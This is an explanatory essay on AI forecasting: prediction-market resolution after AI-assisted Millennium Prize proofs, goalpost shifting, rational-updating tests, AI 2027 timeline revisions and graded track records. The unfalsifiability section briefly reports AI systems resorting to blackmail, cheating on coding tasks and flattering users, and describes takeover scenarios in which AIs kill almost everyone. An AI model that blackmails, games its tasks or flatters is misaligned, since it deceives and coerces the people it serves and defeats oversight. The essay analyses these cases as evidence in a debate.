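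On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. He had worked with Claude, and released about 17 million lines of Lean code without a paper. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). A week before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters had still expected a solution in about 2035 (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

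AI has therefore helped to solve two of the problems. But traders who bet on this may wait years to be paid, and some may lose.

#### Waiting for Clay

Clay's procedure is slow by design. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, adopted in 2018, requires a solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. Clay then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, which has no fixed deadline. If experts think the solution is likely to be correct, Clay can relax its conditions for the publication, but not the two-year wait.

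OpenAI posted its paper itself and Alpöge released only code, so the two-year wait after journal publication had not begun for either proof. If a suitable journal published one of them in December 2026, Clay could not award a prize under its current rules until December 2028.

*When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, a contract listed through the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, pays only if Clay officially announces an award by a given date. At one point traders put the chance of an award at 3% before 2027, 13% before 2028 and 33% before 2029. An award before 2028 would require a solution published before 2026, which rules out both of the new proofs, so anyone who bought the "before 2028" contract because of them was betting that Clay would change its rules. Even an award before 2029 would require publication by the end of 2026.

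The Clay Mathematics Institute has the power to do so but has given no sign that it will. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, welcomed the Riemann proof as a moment of "enormous historic significance", but said the path to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous and defended the unhurried pace of the institute's evaluations. Having a computer verify 17 million lines of code does not give mathematicians that understanding.

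Another problem is that the contract requires a "positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof", while Clay's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem accepts a proof of any of four statements. Statements A and B are that the equations always behave well, while C and D are that they can break down. OpenAI proved C and D, which it described as the versions that "would result in a disproof".

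Clay's rules treat both directions alike for this problem, so Clay could award the prize while traders argued over whether the contract should pay. Those who bet on Yes could reply that C is one of the original statements and that OpenAI proved it. They have the better argument, because under its opening sentence the contract pays for an award on any unsolved problem. But a sentence borrowed from ordinary mathematical usage has created a doubt that doesn't arise under Clay's rules.

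OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize matters less, because Clay doesn't accept direct submissions and the contract pays even if the winner declines the money.

#### Papers and human insight

Other contracts don't require an award from Clay. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires either a peer-reviewed paper or "an officially accepted CMI submission", meaning one accepted by Clay. Clay takes no submissions, so only a paper can meet this requirement. People may design, train and prompt the AI, but may not add any new mathematical insight.

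For the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem. When some agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the mathematicians coordinating the work did not contribute as subject experts.

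On this evidence the proof should pass, because the mathematical ideas came from the agents. A judge could object that choosing which ideas to share also requires insight. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the result as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models. In the comments on a similar Manifold question, a trader asked what would happen if AI played a major role but a person got the prize, and was told that no part of the solution could come from a human.

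The Riemann proof would probably fail because it used human insight, on any ordinary reading of the term, even if Claude did most of the mathematics. Alpöge proposed the initial strategy and recalled steering the work toward combining two ideas from a simpler setting before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

It has a better chance under Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*, which requires only that the result appear in a reputable journal, that it win general acceptance, and that AI be credited as the principal solver. So the answer could depend on how Alpöge divides the credit in a paper that doesn't exist yet.

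Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) uses another standard, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish its proof or disproof. This avoids the trouble over statements C and D, but "independently" is open to argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes OpenAI's agents as both autonomous and under the direction of mathematicians.

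Timing rules also differ. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* resolves to the year the qualifying paper first became public, even as a preprint. If a journal accepts OpenAI's 2026 paper in 2028, the answer will still be 2026. A trader who correctly predicted both the proof and the long wait for a journal could still pick the wrong year by overlooking this rule.

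The table applies the main contracts to both proofs as of early December 2026.

| Contract | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Solflare: award announced by Clay | No award possible before December 2028 under current rules; dispute likely over "disproof" | No award possible before December 2028 under current rules |
| Manifold: peer-reviewed paper, no human insight, before 2030 | Yes if a journal publishes it in time, on the more natural reading | Probably does not qualify |
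| Manifold: AI as principal solver, before 2032 | Yes after publication and general acceptance | Depends on the credit in a future paper |
| Metaculus: AI working independently | Arguable, after publication | Probably does not qualify |

A question can also be too narrow. Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* followed a newspaper report that the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and Google DeepMind were close to a solution. It resolves Yes only if that team publishes one. Someone who bought Yes because they expected AI to solve the problem in 2026 was right about AI, but the proof doesn't count because it came from OpenAI.

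The contracts that have already resolved are less informative, because there was no new proof and so nobody had to interpret the resolution criteria. Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) had a deadline of July 2025 and resolved No, with a final forecast of 0.1%. Manifold's question of the same name resolved No that month too. According to Orrery's *Resolution Risk*, a Polymarket contract on whether anyone would solve one of the problems before the end of 2025 also resolved No.

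#### Letting a computer check the answer

A question about mathematics could avoid most of these delays by asking whether Lean accepts a proof of a particular statement, since checking would take hours or days instead of years. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* lists formal versions of several of the problems, and counts a proof of any of the four Navier–Stokes statements as a solution.

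Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the right one. PostQuantum examined claimed solutions from the company AIX and found that four of its six final theorems assumed extra premises in place of the hard mathematics. Lean will accept the theorem "if P is true, then P is true", but this doesn't prove P. The list also has no usable statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the seven problems.

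These checks are worth making, and experts can do most of them before the question opens. Both of the 2026 proofs would have met a Lean criterion almost immediately, but that criterion would not have settled how much of the work AI did. Few questions about AI outside mathematics can be resolved with a tool like Lean.

### Who decides

When a question's wording is ambiguous, the outcome depends on who resolves it. On Manifold this is usually the person who wrote the question, who knows what they meant but may have to add rules as the case develops. In Manifold's *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*, a market about an earlier claim to have solved the problem, traders predicted how the proof would fail if it was wrong. In December 2025 the market's creator clarified which version of the proof would count, and two days later which kind of failure would take priority. Both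 clarifications were reasonable, but some people had already bet without them.

Metaculus staff decide how questions resolve, although the AGI questions also provide for a vote by the question's author and two AI experts if people disagree. Kalshi also makes its own rulings. Platforms can reach different conclusions about the same event. Cardi B took part in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, but it wasn't clear whether she had performed. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Kalshi treated the result as ambiguous while Polymarket paid out.

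Polymarket often leaves contested cases to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Someone proposes an answer, and if others challenge it twice, the holders vote. Those who own more tokens get more votes. Polymarket used this system for its contract on the Millennium problems.

In June 2026, traders disputed a Polymarket contract on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by May 31. On June 1, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin in the last week of May. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* reports that the price of Yes rose to 81% within hours. Polymarket then posted a clarification that the sale had to be confirmed, not just made, by the deadline, and the price fell almost to zero. Traders twice challenged the proposed answer of No, which sent the case to a vote. The Defiant (2026) quotes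 one analyst's complaint that large token holders exploit ambiguous rules to get the answer they want.

The distinction between an event and its confirmation also matters for AI. A company may have a system that meets some definition of AGI months before it tells anybody, so a contract with a deadline should specify which date counts.

Traders have also disagreed over who should judge an AI question. The Manifold market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 linked to Metaculus's question, but its own rule required "industry experts" to agree that somebody had achieved it. One commenter refused to bet on those terms, saying that industry experts are biased. But the trader who bet No because of Montezuma's Revenge was relying on the Metaculus criteria, which an industry expert might ignore. The 29% price therefore mixed forecasts of a video game result with forecasts of what people in the industry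 would say.

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. His judgment alone resolves the question, so it doesn't depend on a test that could become obsolete or never be run. He can also take account of abilities or weaknesses that nobody thought of in 2022.

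But, as with any named judge, forecasters must predict Bostrom's behavior as well as the technology. He might have a higher standard than most people, or prefer not to make a public announcement. He was born in 1973, so a question that stays open for many decades also needs a substitute judge. The criterion also allows him to change his mind about what AGI means as the systems improve.

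## Moving goalposts and claims that nothing could refute

The XPT question lets Nick Bostrom decide later what counts as AGI. Most people who make claims about AI have the same freedom, because they never wrote down what would prove them wrong. *Goalpost shifting* means changing what would count for or against a claim after evidence has come in, without admitting the change. People can do this by redefining the target, pushing back the date, or giving a new reason for the same conclusion.

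Each of these can also be an honest revision. Someone who says "I expected 2027, I was wrong, and I now expect 2030 for these reasons" has changed their forecast openly, and the old forecast still gets a bad score.

### Redefining the target

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, and Hofstadter said plainly that he had changed his mind. Both facts weaken the possible objection that he lowered his opinion of chess instead of giving the machine credit.

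In 1950, Alan Turing forecast that in about 50 years judges would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questions. GPT-4.5 easily met this standard in 2025, yet few people concluded that it could think. Those who had accepted the test until a machine passed it were moving the goalposts, but the philosopher John Searle was not, because he had argued since 1980 that a program could give all the right answers without understanding them.

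On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped write *A Definition of AGI* but now pointed to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

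If Forrester, a research company, is referring to Marcus's bet with the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, the charge is weak. Marcus and Brundage published their ten tasks, which include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, at the end of 2024, months before the definition came out and well before Astra. Marcus may have two standards, but he didn't invent the harder one to exclude Astra.

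People can also lower the bar for AGI. Huang had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Forrester agrees with him about Astra, but it at least published its own criteria, in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains, but the first of its four stages requires only effective work within one domain under close supervision. Forrester says Astra has reached that stage, which few people would call AGI. It also writes that the stage came a year earlier than anybody thought possible, although it had forecast it for between 2026 and 2030. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports a check that doesn't require a definition of AGI. Economists say that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real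 interest rates should already reflect it.

Some people who expect catastrophe have changed what they are forecasting too. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, announced in August 2026 that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had left these out. The group explained the change, so this isn't goalpost shifting, but the new forecasts are harder to refute because any deliberate slowdown, which the group is calling for, would excuse a missed date.

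### New reasons for an old conclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a small project could build an AI that improved itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about companies that train AI with today's methods. His account of how disaster would happen has changed more than his conclusion. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this technology to become, and he thinks the central difficulty, giving an AI the right goals, is the same in both scenarios.

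Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who dismisses fears of an AI takeover, has also kept his conclusion after evidence appeared against some of his arguments. In January 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots were soon answering such questions. In 2023 he argued that language models are doomed because small errors compound with every word they produce. That is hard to reconcile with the agents that spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. LeCun and Yudkowsky could both reply that they had other reasons all along. Outsiders can't check such a reply unless the person said beforehand how much the conclusion depended on each reason.

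### When "twenty years away" is consistent

In March 2022 Marcus published an article called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. OpenAI released the far more capable GPT-4 a year later, and in November 2024 Marcus wrote that language models had reached the point of diminishing returns. He argues that the first article was mainly about reliability and reasoning, which remained weak. But the article gave no date by which progress had to stall, so he could make much the same claim again.

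People who expect AGI attract a similar complaint, that it is always twenty years away. This can be a perfectly consistent forecast. Suppose the event has a constant chance h of happening per year. The probability that it still hasn't happened after t years is e^(−ht), and the median wait is the t that makes this one half:

median wait = ln 2 / h

If h is 3.5%, the median wait is 0.693/0.035, or about 20 years. The formula doesn't depend on how long people have already waited, so after ten uneventful years the median wait is still about 20 years. A forecaster who said "twenty years" in 2000, 2010 and 2020 could have held the same view throughout.

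The forecaster does have to believe that neither the wait nor the progress made during it is evidence about h. Someone who is unsure of h should push the date back by more than the time that has passed. Suppose they think h is equally likely to be 7% or 1%. Their median is about 23 years. If ten years pass without the event, the lower rate becomes more likely, and the median moves to 33 years from that point. But someone who thinks AI has progressed a lot should raise h and bring the date closer. If they keep saying twenty years, they need to explain why the progress didn't raise h.

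### A test for revisions

A rational forecaster can't expect their own probability to drift in a known direction. If they expect to say 60% next year, they should say 60% now. Downward revisions can still be more common than upward ones. At the constant rate above, the chance of AGI within 20 years is 50%. After ten years, there is a 29% chance that AGI has arrived, which raises the forecast to 100%, and a 71% chance that it hasn't, which lowers the forecast for the same deadline to 29%. The average, weighted by these chances, is still 50%. A forecast that falls every year until AGI arrives may therefore be rational.

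Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test based on the size of the revisions. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof is short. When the forecast changes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

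(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

Because p′ must equal p on average, the right-hand side is zero on average.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

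Now suppose G starts at 50% on a question about AI and swings between 50% and 70% whenever there is news. Each swing adds 0.04 to G's movement. After six swings the total is 0.24, but G is back at 50%, as uncertain as at the start. This looks like overreaction, although a rational forecaster could have had an unlucky run of contradictory news. For a single forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's simplest cutoff for ruling out such bad luck with 95% confidence is a movement of 5, which would take G 125 swings. A more complicated proof lowers the cutoff to 2.07, or 52 swings, and their simulations suggest that the true figure is about 1.31, or 33 swings. Few people publish that many large revisions on one question. The test also cannot show that a single forecaster moved too little.

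The test is more useful for large collections of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, made by more than 3,000 people between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the forecasters' growing certainty justified. People who revised their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

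### How the authors of *AI 2027* changed their dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI. His co-author Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the think tank RAND, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Both have repeatedly changed their forecasts of when AGI will arrive, by which they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives their median dates, mostly from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

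| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some of the early entries are rough. Lifland worked out the 2070 figure, for example, from Kokotajlo's 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

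In early 2026 several newspapers exaggerated how far Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast of doom. They compared 2027, the most likely year at the time the scenario was published, with later medians or with results from a model that used Lifland's assumptions. The most likely year is earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 at publication, and the Astral Codex Ten announcement had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He pushed his median back by more than two years over the following nine months. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland acknowledged that the scenario's name had contributed to people's focus on 2027.

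Then the dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed this to faster progress on long coding tasks. Kokotajlo had also lowered his requirement for an *automated coder*, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. He had thought it would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one year. That change brings the date closer even if the measured trend stays the same, so reporting it separately was right.

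By August, three methods of forecasting when the automated coder would arrive gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists his median as November 2027, Brendan Halstead's as January 2029 and Lifland's as January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that the coder would arrive after October 2070.

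Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive of their models, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

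The surprise was partly a return to an earlier view. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group had come to expect AI to help less with research before that point.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that many people who revised their dates after METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves been describing the acceleration. In effect, he accused them of predictable drift. The table gives this some support. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, as if he had reacted too little each time. But he was responding to different things, including unexpectedly good results on mathematics tests in 2022 and early versions of his own model in 2024, and any forecaster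 can be surprised several times in the same direction.

The movement test can't settle the matter. Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was about 50% in January 2025 and, according to Lifland, about 20% in early 2026. If it was back at 50% in November, the middle of the group's range, his movement was 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, and he was as uncertain as when he started. The outcome will add 0.25, whether or not AGI arrives by the deadline. The total of 0.43 is more than the 0.25 expected of a rational forecaster but far below even the cutoff of 1.31. The last forecast is also for a slightly different event, because of the August decision to assume no slowdown.

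Forecasts of dates are even harder to test than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a forecaster publishes only the expected value of some quantity, any series of revisions, however erratic, could be rational, because the possible values might be spread very widely. Medians have the same problem, and we would need the full distribution behind each one to judge whether the revisions were reasonable.

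The AI Futures Project appears to have revised its forecasts honestly, judging by what it has published. It listed its old dates and usually gave reasons for changing them. But its forecasters still shouldn't get to choose which date they are judged on. If AGI arrives in 2027, Kokotajlo should get credit for his forecasts from late 2022 to January 2025, and a worse score for those he made in the winter of 2025–26.

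### Is the argument for doom unfalsifiable?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the more serious charge that no evidence could ever count against Yudkowsky and Soares's claims. The three have a stake in the dispute, because they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and say their critics accuse them of destroying the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI strange goals that its developers can't predict, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream, and that an AI with such goals would kill everyone once it was powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues consider this theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has no testable implications for earlier systems, though they don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting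 to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues think anyone could explain away good behaviour in this way. In their example, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but we don't believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, because we have long experience of coworkers and nobody trained this one to bring cookies regardless of motive.

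The two sides also disagree about how to interpret AI misbehaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and ChatGPT flattering its users. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all very human. However, an AI that learned from human writing would probably misbehave in human ways whatever its underlying goals were, so these cases are weak evidence for either theory over the other.

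A better defence is that a theory can predict an endpoint without predicting the path. We can be almost certain that a novice will lose to a chess grandmaster even if we can't predict a single move. This is a valid reply to the demand for early signs, but we are confident about the novice because we know the results of countless earlier games. We have no such record for superintelligence, so the prediction depends on how good the theoretical argument is. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the idea that only empirical evidence should count. That objection is reasonable, but a theoretical argument with little empirical support rarely justifies near certainty.

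A theory that doesn't predict the path to its outcome also loses credibility when a rival predicts that path correctly. Suppose the doom theory doesn't specify how AI will behave before it becomes powerful, and so implies a 50% chance that early chatbots will mostly behave well. A rival theory, that AI will stay manageable, puts the chance at 90%. If the chatbots mostly behave well, the Bayes factor is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 in the rival's favour. An observer who considers only these two theories and had given doom a 20% chance should now give it about 12%.

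If the doom theorists had instead said in advance that weak AIs would probably behave well, because rebellion makes sense only for an AI that can win, they might have given good behavior a probability of 85%. The Bayes factor would then have been about 1.06, and the observer's probability would have fallen from 20% to 19%. The theorists can't claim the 85% after seeing how the chatbots behaved.

For scoring, it makes a large difference whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or made claims so vague that they fitted anything, although Barnett and colleagues say it makes none. A vague theory loses a modest amount of support, as in the first example. A theory that gave well-behaved chatbots only a 10% chance would have lost by a factor of nine. To find out which applies, someone would have to check what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before the chatbots existed.

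The size of the loss also depends on the rival view. Many people who dismissed the danger thought AI like today's was decades away, so they can't claim the 90%.

### What would refute the claim that AI is manageable?

Barnett and colleagues expect companies to make AI safe in the way that manufacturers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing problems as they appear. They cite how much more controllable OpenAI's models became between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But an optimist can dismiss any new failure as a problem that has been noticed and will be fixed, much as a pessimist can dismiss any success as deception. Their essay doesn't name any failure short of a catastrophe that would change their minds.

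People who think developers can find and fix the faults in AI models could name observations that would count against their view. If they are right, developers should be able to remove a known fault, and it should stay removed as models become more capable. A form of deception that came back in several generations of models, despite determined efforts to train it out, would count against the view. So would a serious fault that had gone unnoticed for years.

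Their argument also depends on how fast AI advances. They expect a long period in which AI is neither harmless nor unstoppable, and they compare AI in that period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. Lifland told AXRP that his median time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten. If Barnett and colleagues published a distribution for the same interval, outsiders could score both forecasts once superintelligence arrived, or earlier if it took much longer than Lifland expected.

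### Commitments made in advance

Writing down the criteria beforehand makes it much harder to change them quietly. Greenblatt of Redwood Research can't easily decide later that his milestones for 2026 meant nothing, because he said in advance how they would change his forecast. The AI Futures Project similarly compares events with its scenario and adjusts its dates if progress is faster or slower. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's, and they later raised this to about 75%.

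However, committing to a proxy in advance doesn't make it a good one. The scenario's largest numerical error concerned how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, as measured by a particular survey. The authors think AI is much more prominent than it was a year earlier, even though the survey doesn't reflect it, and they wonder whether they chose the wrong measure. They may well be right, but they had named the survey in advance, so they reported the forecast as a miss.

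Nobody can commit another person to admitting a mistake. In the Manifold market *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether Yudkowsky will say he was wrong. The condition is met if advanced AI systems receive a larger share of world output than human workers do and some people are still alive two years later. If everyone is dead, the market resolves N/A. The price was 46%. Yudkowsky didn't write the rules, though, and may not think two years is long enough to show he was wrong.

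*AI 2027* shows why he might not. In the ending where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and 2028 and 2029 seem fine for most people. The AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, once they have enough robots and factories to survive without human help. Lifland said on AXRP that the authors had no strong view about the length of this delay. People who expect catastrophe can treat each peaceful year after superintelligence as part of the delay unless they set a limit in advance.

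## Grading a track record: how the choice of questions and weights decides the verdict

Even when forecasts are precise and nobody has quietly revised them, someone has to decide which ones to count and how much weight to give each. In the autumn of 2026, two reviews of recent AI forecasts reached nearly opposite conclusions. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known predictions, reported that only one in five had come true. Seven weeks later Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, concluded that almost everyone had expected too little of AI. Both conclusions can be right because the reviews counted different forecasts.

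### Loud predictions and ordinary ones

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. It listed 11 on September 4, 2026, of which five had settled. The one success was a forecast that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years
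- Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Dario Amodei's forecast about 90% of code, which the Ledger treats as a plain miss

Predictions usually become famous by being bold. If Hinton had predicted that hospitals would still employ radiologists in 2021, few people would remember it. A list of famous predictions will therefore tend to have a low success rate even if most forecasters are well calibrated. Five predictions are also a very small sample. If half of all such predictions came true in the long run, a random five would include at most one success 19% of the time.

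The list of forecasts being graded can also change. In mid-August, AI Forecast Ledger had 12 entries. One of them, a forecast about agents earning revenue, was gone by September. Its removal didn't affect the score, because the site counts only settled forecasts, but a grader who can drop open forecasts can affect the eventual result.

The Ledger grades Hinton on whether AI displaced radiologists, whose number in the US rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Displacement is a fair test of his advice to stop training radiologists, but not of his claim that AI would read scans better than they do.

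Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, himself and *superforecasters* (people with top records on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments). Many of these forecasts came from surveys and a standing panel, so they didn't have to be well known to be included.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
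|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
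| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The survey's median forecast was wrong by about 28 years. Todd also did badly on this question. He gave only a 7% chance that the event would happen by December 2027, which gets a log score of 2.66.

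Todd's review is itself biased toward finding underestimates, because he wrote it in October 2026 and several of the forecasts were for the end of the year. A forecast for December that is too low can be obviously wrong by July, but nobody can be sure that one is too high until December. Todd thinks his own median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high, but it had not yet counted as a miss. This timing can't explain errors as large as those on FrontierMath, but it makes "almost everyone underestimated it" a little easier to say in October than in January.

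The two reviews agree more about company leaders. Todd found them slightly too optimistic, and suggests that people who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. On the Ledger, a forecast that comes true a few months late scores the same as one that never comes true. Both methods are reasonable, because a year's delay matters more to somebody deciding whether to retrain this year than to somebody planning for the next decade.

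Todd also points out that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and were right. The underestimates were about what AI can do and what people pay for it.

None of the Ledger's 11 forecasts was about solving an open problem in mathematics, so it had no entry that could record the biggest of these surprises. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported in November that an Anthropic mathematician had posted a claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and linked the news to two open forecasts, one about a superhuman coder and the other about weakly general AI.

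Graders have to decide what counts as one forecast. In December 2024 the *National Law Review* published 65 expert predictions about AI and law, which Predictions Observatory's team split into 141 separate claims, according to its *Predictions Ranking Methodology*. With claims counted separately, an expert who put four easy claims into one paragraph would get four successes instead of one.

### What one correct forecast proves

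The Ledger lists one success, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had disagreed with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who expected AI to improve more smoothly. They looked for a question that would soon test their views, and by early 2022 had settled on whether an AI built before the contest would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky above 16%.

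In July 2025 an AI from Google DeepMind scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the cutoff for gold. If Christiano's forecast of a gold is taken as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, the Bayes factor is 0.16/0.08, or 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. An observer who had thought Christiano's general view three times as credible as Yudkowsky's should still favour Christiano, by 3 to 2. Without a gold, the factor would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano had said in advance that a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which is the same factor of 2.

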